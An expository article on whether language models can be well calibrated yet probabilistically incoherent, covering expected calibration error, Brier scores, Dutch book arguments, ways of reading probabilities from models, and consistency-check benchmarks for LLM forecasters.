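# Can a language model be well calibrated yet probabilistically incoherent?

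## What calibration and coherence measure, and how a model's probability is obtained

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now ask these programs for probabilities, such as the chance that a central bank will raise its rate in July, that a regulator will approve a drug, or that an answer the model has just given is correct. Software may act on these probabilities, for instance by passing a case to a human when the probability falls below a threshold. There are two long-established ways to check how good such probabilities are.

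A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with one another, which we can check without knowing what happened. For example, a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow 70% and no rain tomorrow 50% is incoherent because the two must add up to 100%. Calibration does not guarantee coherence, and language models are useful for studying the difference because we can ask the same model the same question in many wordings.

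### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster answers forty yes-or-no questions and uses only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The forecaster is calibrated at 0.2 and 0.7 and overconfident at 0.9, where a quarter of the events failed to happen instead of a tenth. Real forecasts take many values, so researchers usually sort them into ten bins of equal width and compare, bin by bin, the average forecast with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

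$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

Here N is the number of questions, n_b the number in bin b, p̄_b their average forecast and ȳ_b the share that came true. The table gives (20/40) × 0.15 = 0.075, an average gap of 7.5 percentage points.

Calibration is measured as an average over questions. If five of the ten events at 0.7 were certain and the other five each had a probability of 0.4, the forecaster would look calibrated at 0.7 despite having assigned the wrong probability to every event.

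The Brier score works question by question. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster minimizes its expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. The forty forecasts above score 0.1975. A standard decomposition separates calibration from the other things that affect the score: Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability (0.0113 in the table) is a squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution (0.0538) measures how far event frequencies in the forecaster's groups differ from the overall frequency, and uncertainty (0.2400) depends only on that overall frequency.

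Twenty-four of the forty events happened, so a forecaster who said 0.6 every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, even though the forecasts wouldn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. For this reason Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared models with a constant forecast of this kind on questions from Polymarket, a market where traders bet on events. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, four of Anthropic's Claude models, without search tools, had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the constant forecast.

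Some authors use "calibration" for a different property, which is whether higher confidence goes with more success, regardless of the level of the numbers, as Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. For example, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra state its chance of settling each of a set of open mathematical conjectures and then try 87 of them. The stated chances had a ranking score of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. Halving every stated chance would not change that score. Anyone using a probability at face value, in a bet or a cost calculation, needs calibration in the sense of frequencies.

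### Coherence and the Dutch book

The experiments on language models mostly test four rules.

- Complements sum to one: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- A conjunction is no likelier than either part: P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and likewise for B.
- The product rule holds: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).
- Equivalent wordings get equal probabilities: if A and B are true in exactly the same circumstances, P(A) = P(B).

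Probability theory defines the probability of "B given A" by the product rule. The other rules follow from three axioms listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a tautology has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. A and not-A are incompatible and one of them must be true, so their probabilities sum to 1. A splits into "A and B" and "A and not B", whose probabilities add up to P(A), so neither can exceed P(A).

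Coherence requires more than passing such checks one at a time. Two statements A and B allow four possible worlds (both true, only A, only B, neither). A probability distribution gives each world a nonnegative weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the probability of any statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single choice of weights reproduces all of them. For example, P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.2 are incoherent. The conjunction is less likely than either statement, as it should be, but the probability that at least one statement is true would have to be 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is more than 1.

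Coherence does not depend on what actually happens. A forecaster who puts 0.99 on a falsehood and 0.01 on its negation is still coherent. Researchers can therefore test coherence on questions whose answers nobody will know for years.

According to an old argument, incoherence costs money. Suppose a forecaster puts 0.6 on an event and 0.6 on its complement, and treats these as fair prices. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, because it expects to break even on each. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whether or not the event happens. If both prices were 0.4, the bettor would instead buy both tickets from the forecaster for 80 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that the forecaster considers fair but that guarantees it a loss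 is called a Dutch book. For a pair of bets like these, the guaranteed loss is the absolute difference between the sum of the two prices and one, multiplied by the ticket's payout.

The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem behind it in 1931. De Finetti called a person's probabilities coherent if no competitor can choose stakes on the events that guarantee the competitor a win (translated by Mundici, 2021, in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*). *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021) states the theorem that prices for finitely many events have this property exactly when they extend to a probability over all combinations of the events. A finite set of probabilities is therefore consistent with the probability axioms exactly when there is no Dutch book against it.

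The reason is geometric. If we list the events in a fixed order, we can write each possible world as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each event that is true in that world. For an event and its complement, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent price lists are the weighted averages of the worlds. In this example they form the line segment between the two points, where the prices sum to one, and the list (0.6, 0.6) lies off it. Whenever a list lies outside the region of weighted averages, some flat surface separates it from every world, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book. Here the direction is (1, 1), which means one ticket of each kind. If the list lies inside the region, the forecaster's gains and losses average to zero under the corresponding weights, so they cannot all be losses. The same argument covers conditional probabilities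 if we add a bet on B that is called off if A is false. Philosophers accept the mathematics but disagree about how much a merely possible sure loss should worry someone who can decline to bet.

### Three ways to read a probability from a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers need a procedure, or readout, to turn these token probabilities into a probability that a statement is true.

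The simplest way to obtain a model's probability is to have the model write it as part of its answer, which is called a verbalized probability. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which requests a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among four options. This method works with any model, including those whose companies give users only the output text. However, the numbers tend to be coarse. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model with freely available weights, on 960 yes-or-no questions. The model's written probabilities took only eight distinct values, and 70% of the probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05.

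To obtain a first-token probability, the researcher asks a yes-or-no question and reads the probabilities the model assigns to candidate tokens at the point where its answer would begin. Li and colleagues took the hundred most likely tokens, added up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" (capitalized, with a leading space and so on), did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. If "yes" tokens had 0.54 and "no" tokens 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other words, the probability of "yes" would be 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. It also suits reasoning models poorly because, as Moran and Whiting note, the text a model writes while reasoning predetermines the probabilities of its final answer, and one would need many samples to correct for this.

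The third readout is the sampled frequency, which the researcher gets by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up. If the model answers immediately with a single word, sampled from its unaltered token probabilities, the frequency estimates the first-token probability. If the model reasons first, the frequency averages over many lines of reasoning. Sampling also adds noise. With 100 repetitions and a true rate of one half, the frequency has a standard error of 0.05, so the frequencies of an event and its complement, sampled separately, will typically sum to a value several hundredths away from one even when the model is perfectly coherent.

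These readouts can disagree for good reasons. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and who must answer yes or no, can sensibly say yes every time. A model that behaves this way has a sampled frequency of 1.0 and a verbalized probability of 0.7. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for travel destinations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave two different answers across 300 requests to name a single destination, but gave 35 when asked once for a full list with probabilities.

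Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so it is similar to the first-token readout but suits longer answers. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which was better calibrated, the written confidence or the token score. The gap between the two kinds of measure can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an ECE in African languages of 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English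 the two were about equal.

The choice of readout affects measured coherence. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two first-token probabilities summed to 0.74 on average, and the two verbalized probabilities summed to 1.05. Coherent probabilities would sum to 1, so the same model erred in opposite directions depending on the readout. A measured violation may come from the model or from the readout, and researchers cannot tell which from a single readout. The source of the error matters a great deal for any claim about what the model "believes", but less for an agent that bets on the probabilities it writes down, because a bettor can exploit those probabilities wherever the error arose.

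### How well calibrated current models are

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models were reasonably well calibrated in aggregate. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the raw model was well calibrated but became less so with the further training that turned it into a product.

The 2026 evidence is mixed, and models vary widely. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four groups: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability that each answer was right. One human volunteer did this once, with internet access and a minute per question.

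| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The benchmark's main ranking uses the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The ECE column measures calibration, and Claude Opus 4.5 has about twice the ECE of GPT-5 Standard at nearly the same accuracy. Models were sometimes underconfident rather than overconfident. On the unknowable questions, strong models often stated 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right, but were right more often than that.

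*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested newer models, released up to September 2026, on 287 questions about real events. All the questions were posed as of July 1, 2026, and the search tools returned only material published before that date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had an ECE of 0.110, although the two were almost equally accurate. Access to the search tools lowered the calibration error of seven of the eight models that had it.

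GPT-6 Astra's ECE of 0.058 is roughly what perfect calibration would produce at this sample size. Chance alone creates gaps between forecasts and outcomes in small bins, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 287 forecasts fell evenly across ten bins would still average an ECE of about 0.06. The best results on ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions, are also roughly what perfect calibration would produce. A constant forecast, like that of the forecaster who always said 0.6, could also have scored well here. Of the 287 events, 62% happened, so forecasting 0.62 every time would have given no calibration error.

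Other tests found worse calibration. In a question-answering audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, at about 98% on average, but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same task when the documents were clean. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models tested on 568 forecasting questions overestimated how likely events were. Events they gave a probability of about 50% usually happened less often than that. This bias could also make a model incoherent. If the model overestimates whichever statement the question contains, it will give too high a probability to both an event and its complement, and the two will sum to more than one. ConfidenceBench and the July 2026 forecasting questions could not reveal this because the models saw each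 question in only one form.

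## Why a calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent

A calibration test doesn't compare a model's answers with each other, so a model can give conflicting probabilities for the same event and still pass, as long as the events it assigns a given probability happen at that rate overall.

### The two-clue example

Suppose a model judges a large collection of paintings, half of which are forgeries. It has two clues, the pigment and the signature, and each points the right way for 80% of the forgeries and 80% of the genuine paintings. The clues are also independent given the truth, so among the forgeries the signature is right 80% of the time whether or not the pigment is, and the same holds among the genuine paintings. The model uses only the pigment when asked whether a painting is a forgery, and only the signature when asked whether it is not a forgery.

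Out of 100 typical paintings, clue 1 points to X for 40 of the 50 forgeries and 10 of the 50 genuine paintings. So when clue 1 points to X, X is true in 40 of 50 cases, and the model assigns X a probability of 0.8. In the other 50 cases, X is true 10 times, and the model assigns it 0.2. By the same reasoning, the model uses clue 2 to assign "not X" a probability of 0.8 or 0.2.

| Clue 1 points to | Clue 2 points to | Paintings | X true | "Is it X?" | "Is it not X?" | Sum |
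|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 34 | 32 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| X | not X | 16 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| not X | X | 16 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| not X | not X | 34 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The model's answers to both forms of the question are perfectly calibrated. It answers 0.8 to "is it a forgery?" for the 50 paintings in the top two rows, and 40 of those are forgeries. It answers 0.8 to "is it not a forgery?" for the 50 paintings in the second and fourth rows, and 40 of those are genuine. Yet for 32% of the paintings, the two answers sum to 1.6 or 0.4 instead of 1. If each answer were the price of a one-dollar ticket, a bettor could make a guaranteed 60 cents on each of these paintings by buying or selling both tickets at the model's prices.

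The 0.8 answers to "is it X?" cover 34 paintings where X is true 94% of the time and 16 where it is true half the time, which averages to 80%. Someone who sees only this form of the question cannot tell the two groups apart. The usual remedy for poor calibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed at that value, and here it would leave every answer unchanged.

A more extreme model could be incoherent on every item. Suppose it answers "is it X?" with certainty and is always right, but answers 0.5 whenever the question contains "not". Its answers to both forms are again perfectly calibrated, but every pair sums to 1.5 or 0.5 rather than 1.

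Bas van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, described a forecaster in Toronto who makes a similar mistake. When asked whether there will be any precipitation today, the forecaster consults an almanac and answers one in five. When asked about snow, the forecaster looks out at a cold, overcast December sky and answers one in three. Snow is a kind of precipitation, so it cannot be more likely than precipitation. Each answer is a reasonable estimate from its own evidence, and the incoherence comes from using different evidence for related questions. Language models can make the same mistake, because two wordings sent in separate sessions start separate computations, which may not use the same evidence.

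### What calibration does rule out

In the two-clue example, the sum is too high for 16 paintings and too low by the same amount for another 16, so the violations cancel. They must cancel whenever both forms are calibrated.

Let p be the model's answer to "is it X?", let q be its answer to "is it not X?", and let y be 1 if X is true and 0 otherwise. If the X form is calibrated, then among the items where p takes a particular value, the average of y is that value. Averaging over all the values gives mean(p) = mean(y). The same step for the other form gives mean(q) = mean(1 − y). Adding the two equations gives

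$$\mathrm{mean}(p + q) = \mathrm{mean}(y) + \mathrm{mean}(1-y) = 1.$$

So if the two answers sum to more than one on average, at least one of the forms is miscalibrated. We can also put a number on the error. The ECE of a form is at least as large as the difference between its average forecast and the overall frequency, because gaps in different bins can cancel in that difference but cannot cancel in the ECE. It follows that

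$$\mathrm{ECE}_{X} + \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{not }X} \;\ge\; \lvert \mathrm{mean}(p+q) - 1 \rvert .$$

The average sum of a model's probabilities for a label and its negation sets a minimum on its calibration error, even when the correct labels are unknown. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for the two summed to 0.74 on average. The expected calibration errors for the label and its negation must therefore add up to at least 0.26, so at least one of them is 0.13 or more. The model's written probabilities summed to 1.05, so the minimum combined error is only 0.05.

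The argument extends to any set of related questions. If a model is calibrated on each question over the same items, its average answers equal the frequencies of the events, and frequencies obey the rules of probability. For example, a model that on average gives "A and B" a higher probability than A must be miscalibrated on at least one of the two. The items must be the same because, if a benchmark uses "is it X?" for one set of items and "is it not X?" for another, the difference between the sets can keep the two averages from summing to one.

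A forecaster can also be incoherent if its answers are calibrated when pooled but not for each form of question separately. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a forecaster is asked on each of 100 days whether it will rain, whether it will rain or snow, and whether it will rain, snow or hail. The forecaster always answers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and there is snow or hail on 60 days. The pooled answers are calibrated, since 60 of the 200 statements given 0.3 were true, as were 50 of the 100 given 0.5. But every day the forecaster gave "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", which is incoherent because the first is true whenever the second is. Checking each question separately exposes the problem, because the forecaster gave 0.3 both to rain, which never happened, and to "rain, snow or hail", which happened on 60% of days. Most benchmarks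 pool questions of many kinds, so their calibration scores can miss this sort of error too.

### Joint calibration forces coherence

A stricter test would group the items by the model's answers to all the related questions at once. A model is jointly calibrated if, within each group, every stated probability matches the frequency of its event.

If a model is jointly calibrated, then among the items where it answers a to "is it X?" and b to "is it not X?", X is true for a share a and false for a share b. X is either true or false for each item, so a + b = 1. This holds for every such group, so every pair of answers sums to one.

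The same proof works for any number of related questions. Each item in a group is in one of the possible worlds described earlier, such as "A true and B false". The frequencies in the group are an average of these worlds, weighted by the share of items in each, and any such average is coherent. Stated probabilities that equal these frequencies are therefore coherent too.

The two-clue model fails this test. When it answered 0.8 to both forms, X was true half the time, so both answers were off by 0.3. So an incoherent model can, in principle, be well calibrated when we check each form of the question separately, but not when we check the forms jointly.

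Joint calibration is hard to measure directly because each combination of answers to related questions needs enough items to estimate a frequency. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B gave eight distinct probabilities, which allows 64 combinations for two questions and more than a billion for ten. A coherence test avoids this problem because a single incoherent set of answers shows that the group it belongs to cannot be jointly calibrated, however its items turn out. Passing the test shows much less, since coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

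Van Fraassen proved a closely related theorem and used it to argue that rational opinions must obey the probability axioms. We take the forecaster's answers about an item and imagine adding more items that receive exactly the same answers. We can choose the new items so that the frequencies come as close to the answers as we like if and only if the answers obey the axioms. On this view, a forecaster is coherent exactly when it could turn out to be jointly calibrated.

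The philosopher James Joyce raised two objections to the argument in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). The first is that the imaginary items are a strong assumption, and it is unclear why a rational person's beliefs should have to satisfy it. The second, more basic objection is that calibration is a poor measure of how close beliefs are to the truth.

### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but uninformative

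An example with four statements, two true and two false, shows why Joyce rejects calibration. A forecaster who gives all four a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 1 to both truths, 0 to one falsehood and 0.1 to the other. The second forecaster is closer to the truth on every statement but has a worse calibration score, because the only statement given a probability of 0.1 is false, so statements at that probability were true 0% of the time instead of 10%.

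Joyce adds a case where aiming for calibration leads to worse beliefs. Suppose someone considers four statements, two true and two false. They have good evidence for the two true statements and give them probabilities of 0.9 each, and they give the two false ones 0.5 each. They then learn that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to lower the probabilities of the false statements, but the only way to be sure of a perfect calibration score is to ignore the evidence and lower the true ones to 0.5.

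A constant forecaster states the same probability every time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a language model becomes one if it attaches its overall accuracy, say 0.7, to every answer it gives. The model is then calibrated on those answers, but whether it is coherent depends on the other probabilities it assigns. If it assigns 0.7 to any answer shown to it, two mutually exclusive answers to the same question get a total of 1.4, which exceeds the coherent maximum of 1. If it instead assigns 0.7 to every statement of one kind and 0.3 to its negation, and these are the true overall frequencies, it is coherent and even jointly calibrated, though it still cannot tell one item from another.

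The opposite case is a dogmatist, who is coherent but wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Every related probability is then either 0 or 1, so no set of bets can guarantee a profit against the forecaster, although anyone who bets against the forecast will almost certainly win.

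### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A theorem in A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) seems to connect the two properties much more tightly. Dawid considered a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain for the next day, learns whether it rained, and then makes the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent in the strong sense that all the forecasts come from one probability distribution over everything that might be observed, updated each day on what has happened so far.

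Suppose we test the forecaster on some of the days. We can choose them by almost any rule, such as "days when the forecast was close to 30%" or "days after a rainy day", as long as we can apply it before knowing whether it rains on the day in question. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. More precisely, the forecaster must assign probability one to the claim that, if the test includes infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinks to zero.

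The proof relies on each forecast being the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome, given everything known the day before. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error (the outcome minus the forecast) therefore averages zero, whatever happened earlier. Such errors cannot keep accumulating in one direction, so their running average tends to zero, much as the share of heads tends to one half for a fair coin.

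A coherent forecaster's probability of one for being calibrated does not guarantee calibration, because it comes from the forecaster's own distribution, which may describe the weather badly. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

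Dawid's example is less extreme. A forecaster believes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of other days. After r rainy days out of n, the forecaster gives the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose that rain actually tends to follow rain. The forecasts will settle near the overall frequency of rain, so they will look calibrated on the whole sequence. But it will rain more often than forecast on days after a rainy day, and the forecaster had given this lasting mismatch a probability of zero.

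Dawid found the result troubling because a coherent forecaster has to treat long-run miscalibration as impossible, however much evidence of it accumulates. Correcting the forecasts in response to that evidence is strictly incoherent, since the original distribution already determined how to respond to every possible history. Dawid thought a sensible forecaster should correct them anyway. The difficulty disappears for a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users never regarded it as infallible and can modify or discard it when its predictions fail. Dawid also wondered whether some coherent distribution might correct itself so well that it could never be miscalibrated, but Oakes (1985) proved that no such distribution exists.

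Dawid's theorem also depends on feedback. Suppose a forecaster must state probabilities for a thousand tosses of a coin before seeing any of them, and the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The coherent forecast is 0.5 for heads on each toss. But the tosses will come up all heads or all tails, so the forecaster knows these forecasts will be miscalibrated. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards a set of events as interchangeable can be sure of being calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. A language model that answers each benchmark question in a fresh session gets no feedback between questions, so the theorem would not apply to it even if it were perfectly coherent.

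### Why the nearest coherent answers are more accurate

Coherence does not guarantee calibration, but an incoherent set of probabilities can always be made more accurate, as measured by squared error. The nearest coherent set, called its projection, has a lower total squared error whatever the outcome.

For a statement and its negation, the projection splits the discrepancy equally. Let d = p + q − 1 be the amount by which the two answers exceed one. The projection subtracts d/2 from each:

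$$p^* = p - \tfrac{d}{2}, \qquad q^* = q - \tfrac{d}{2}.$$

If X is true, the original answers miss the truth by 1 − p and q. These errors differ by d and average q*. After the projection, both equal q*. Two numbers with a given average have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, and here equalizing them lowers the sum by d²/2. If X is false, the same calculation with p and q exchanged gives the same reduction, so we do not need to know whether X is true.

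Joyce works through the pair 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X, which projects to 0.7 and 0.3. The mean squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.09 if X is true, and from 0.50 to 0.49 if X is false. Although the mean error falls in both cases, individual answers can get worse. If X is true, the answer for X improves but the answer for not-X gets slightly worse.

With more questions, the argument is geometric. The coherent sets of probabilities form a convex region whose corners are the possible worlds. Let f be a set of probabilities outside the region and g the nearest point inside it. At g, the directions to f and to any world v form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from g towards v would stay inside the region and end closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from f to v is then at least the sum of the squared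 distances from f to g and from g to v. The total squared error is the squared distance to the actual world, so replacing f with g lowers the error by at least the squared distance between them.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with two events, E and F, where E cannot happen unless F does. A forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F a probability of 0.55, which is incoherent because E cannot be more likely than F. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 for both.

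| What happens | Total squared error at (0.95, 0.55) | Total squared error at (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| F only | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The projection moves each probability by 0.2, so the squared distance between the old and new forecasts is 0.08. The error falls by exactly 0.08 in two of the cases and by 0.48 if F happens without E.

De Finetti proved for squared error that, given any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome. Predd and colleagues proved the same for every scoring rule that is continuous, adds up the scores of the individual answers, and is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Which coherent forecast scores better may depend on the rule. Under these rules, no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent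 one in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the guaranteed improvement over incoherent forecasts to some rules that are not sums of separate scores.

Joyce used this kind of result to answer an old complaint about Dutch books, that losing money has nothing to do with whether one's beliefs are true. He argued that if we care about accuracy for its own sake, incoherent beliefs are defective because we can name more accurate ones without learning anything about the world. He proved the result for every measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions he thought any reasonable measure should meet, without assuming that squared error is the right one. A critic therefore has to reject one of the conditions or deny that beliefs should aim at accuracy in this sense.

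The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with particular coherent alternatives, not with all coherent forecasts. Someone who gives a true statement probability 0.9 and its negation 0.2 is incoherent but has a total squared error of 0.05, while someone certain of the negation is coherent but has a total squared error of 2.

### What the repair does to calibration

In the two-clue example, the projection replaces the conflicting answers with 0.5 and leaves the others alone. Before the repair, each form had a Brier score of 0.16. The discrepancy d is 0.6 or −0.6 for 32% of the paintings, and on those paintings the repair lowers the score by d²/4, or 0.09, per answer. Over all the paintings, the average reduction is 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.0288, so the Brier score falls to about 0.131.

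But the repaired model is no longer calibrated. It answers 0.8 only for the 34 paintings where both clues point to X, and 94% of those are forgeries. Before the repair, the 16 paintings with conflicting clues lowered the frequency for this answer to 80%. Likewise, the model answers 0.2 where the frequency is 6%. Its ECE has risen from zero to 0.096.

In the decomposition of the Brier score, the reliability term rises from 0 to about 0.014, which makes the score worse, but the resolution term, which is subtracted, rises from 0.09 to about 0.132. Recognizing the uncertain paintings therefore improves the model's score much more than underconfidence about the others worsens it.

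Projecting a statement and its negation amounts to averaging two forecasts of X, and research on combining experts' forecasts has found the same effect. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, reports that an average of well-calibrated forecasts can be poorly calibrated and underconfident. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan consider forecasters who each state the correct probability given their own information. They show that if these forecasts sometimes differ, a weighted average with positive weights cannot always equal the correct probability given all the forecasts together.

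This is because averaging ignores the evidence that agreement can add. One clue pointing to X gives odds of 4 to 1. A second, independent clue multiplies these by another 4, which gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, but the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8. That average would be right if both wordings had led the model to the same clue, and we can't tell whether they did from the model's two answers alone. We would also need outcomes. With enough outcomes, we could replace the averages 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.94 and 0.06, which would make the model coherent and jointly calibrated and lower its Brier score further, to about 0.118.

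## Forecasting questions asked in ten logically related ways

The forecasting benchmarks described earlier include only one form of each question. To test coherence, researchers have to write related questions, ask each one separately, and decide how large a discrepancy counts as a failure.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They wanted a way to test models on questions that nobody can mark yet, such as whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035. They wrote 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants and ran four checks:

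- An event and its negation should get probabilities that sum to one.
- Rewordings of a question should get the same probability.
- Forecasts of a quantity that can only move in one direction, such as the world record for the 100 metres, should move in that direction.
- Answers about pairs of events should obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

Each check had its own score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of the negation pairs, 12.5% of the reworded questions, 16% of the one-directional quantities and 59% of the Bayes' rule sets. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. The 59% is hard to compare with the other figures because the Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the rule. Any difference above 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, while the threshold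 for a negation pair is a difference of 0.2.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced these separate scores with a common unit, increased the number of checks to ten and automated question writing. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and later researchers have reused its questions.

### From one question to a set

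Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. They also had language models write questions from July and August 2024 news articles. News mostly covers things that happened, so nearly all questions taken directly from articles would resolve "yes". To correct for this, a model swapped the names in them, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%. All the events happened after the tested models' training data ended.

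GPT-4o wrote the related questions. Some checks combine two events, and pairing events at random would produce absurd questions, such as one about SpaceX's valuation given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model therefore rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected any set whose questions did not have the intended logical relation, such as a supposed negation with slightly different resolution criteria.

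The forecasters, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, then received each question in a separate query, so they never saw the related questions together. They were asked to give only a number in some runs and to reason first in others, so all the results concern verbalized probabilities. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions per check.

| Check | Questions asked | Condition for coherence |
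|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A reworded | the two are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) and at most 1 |
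| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
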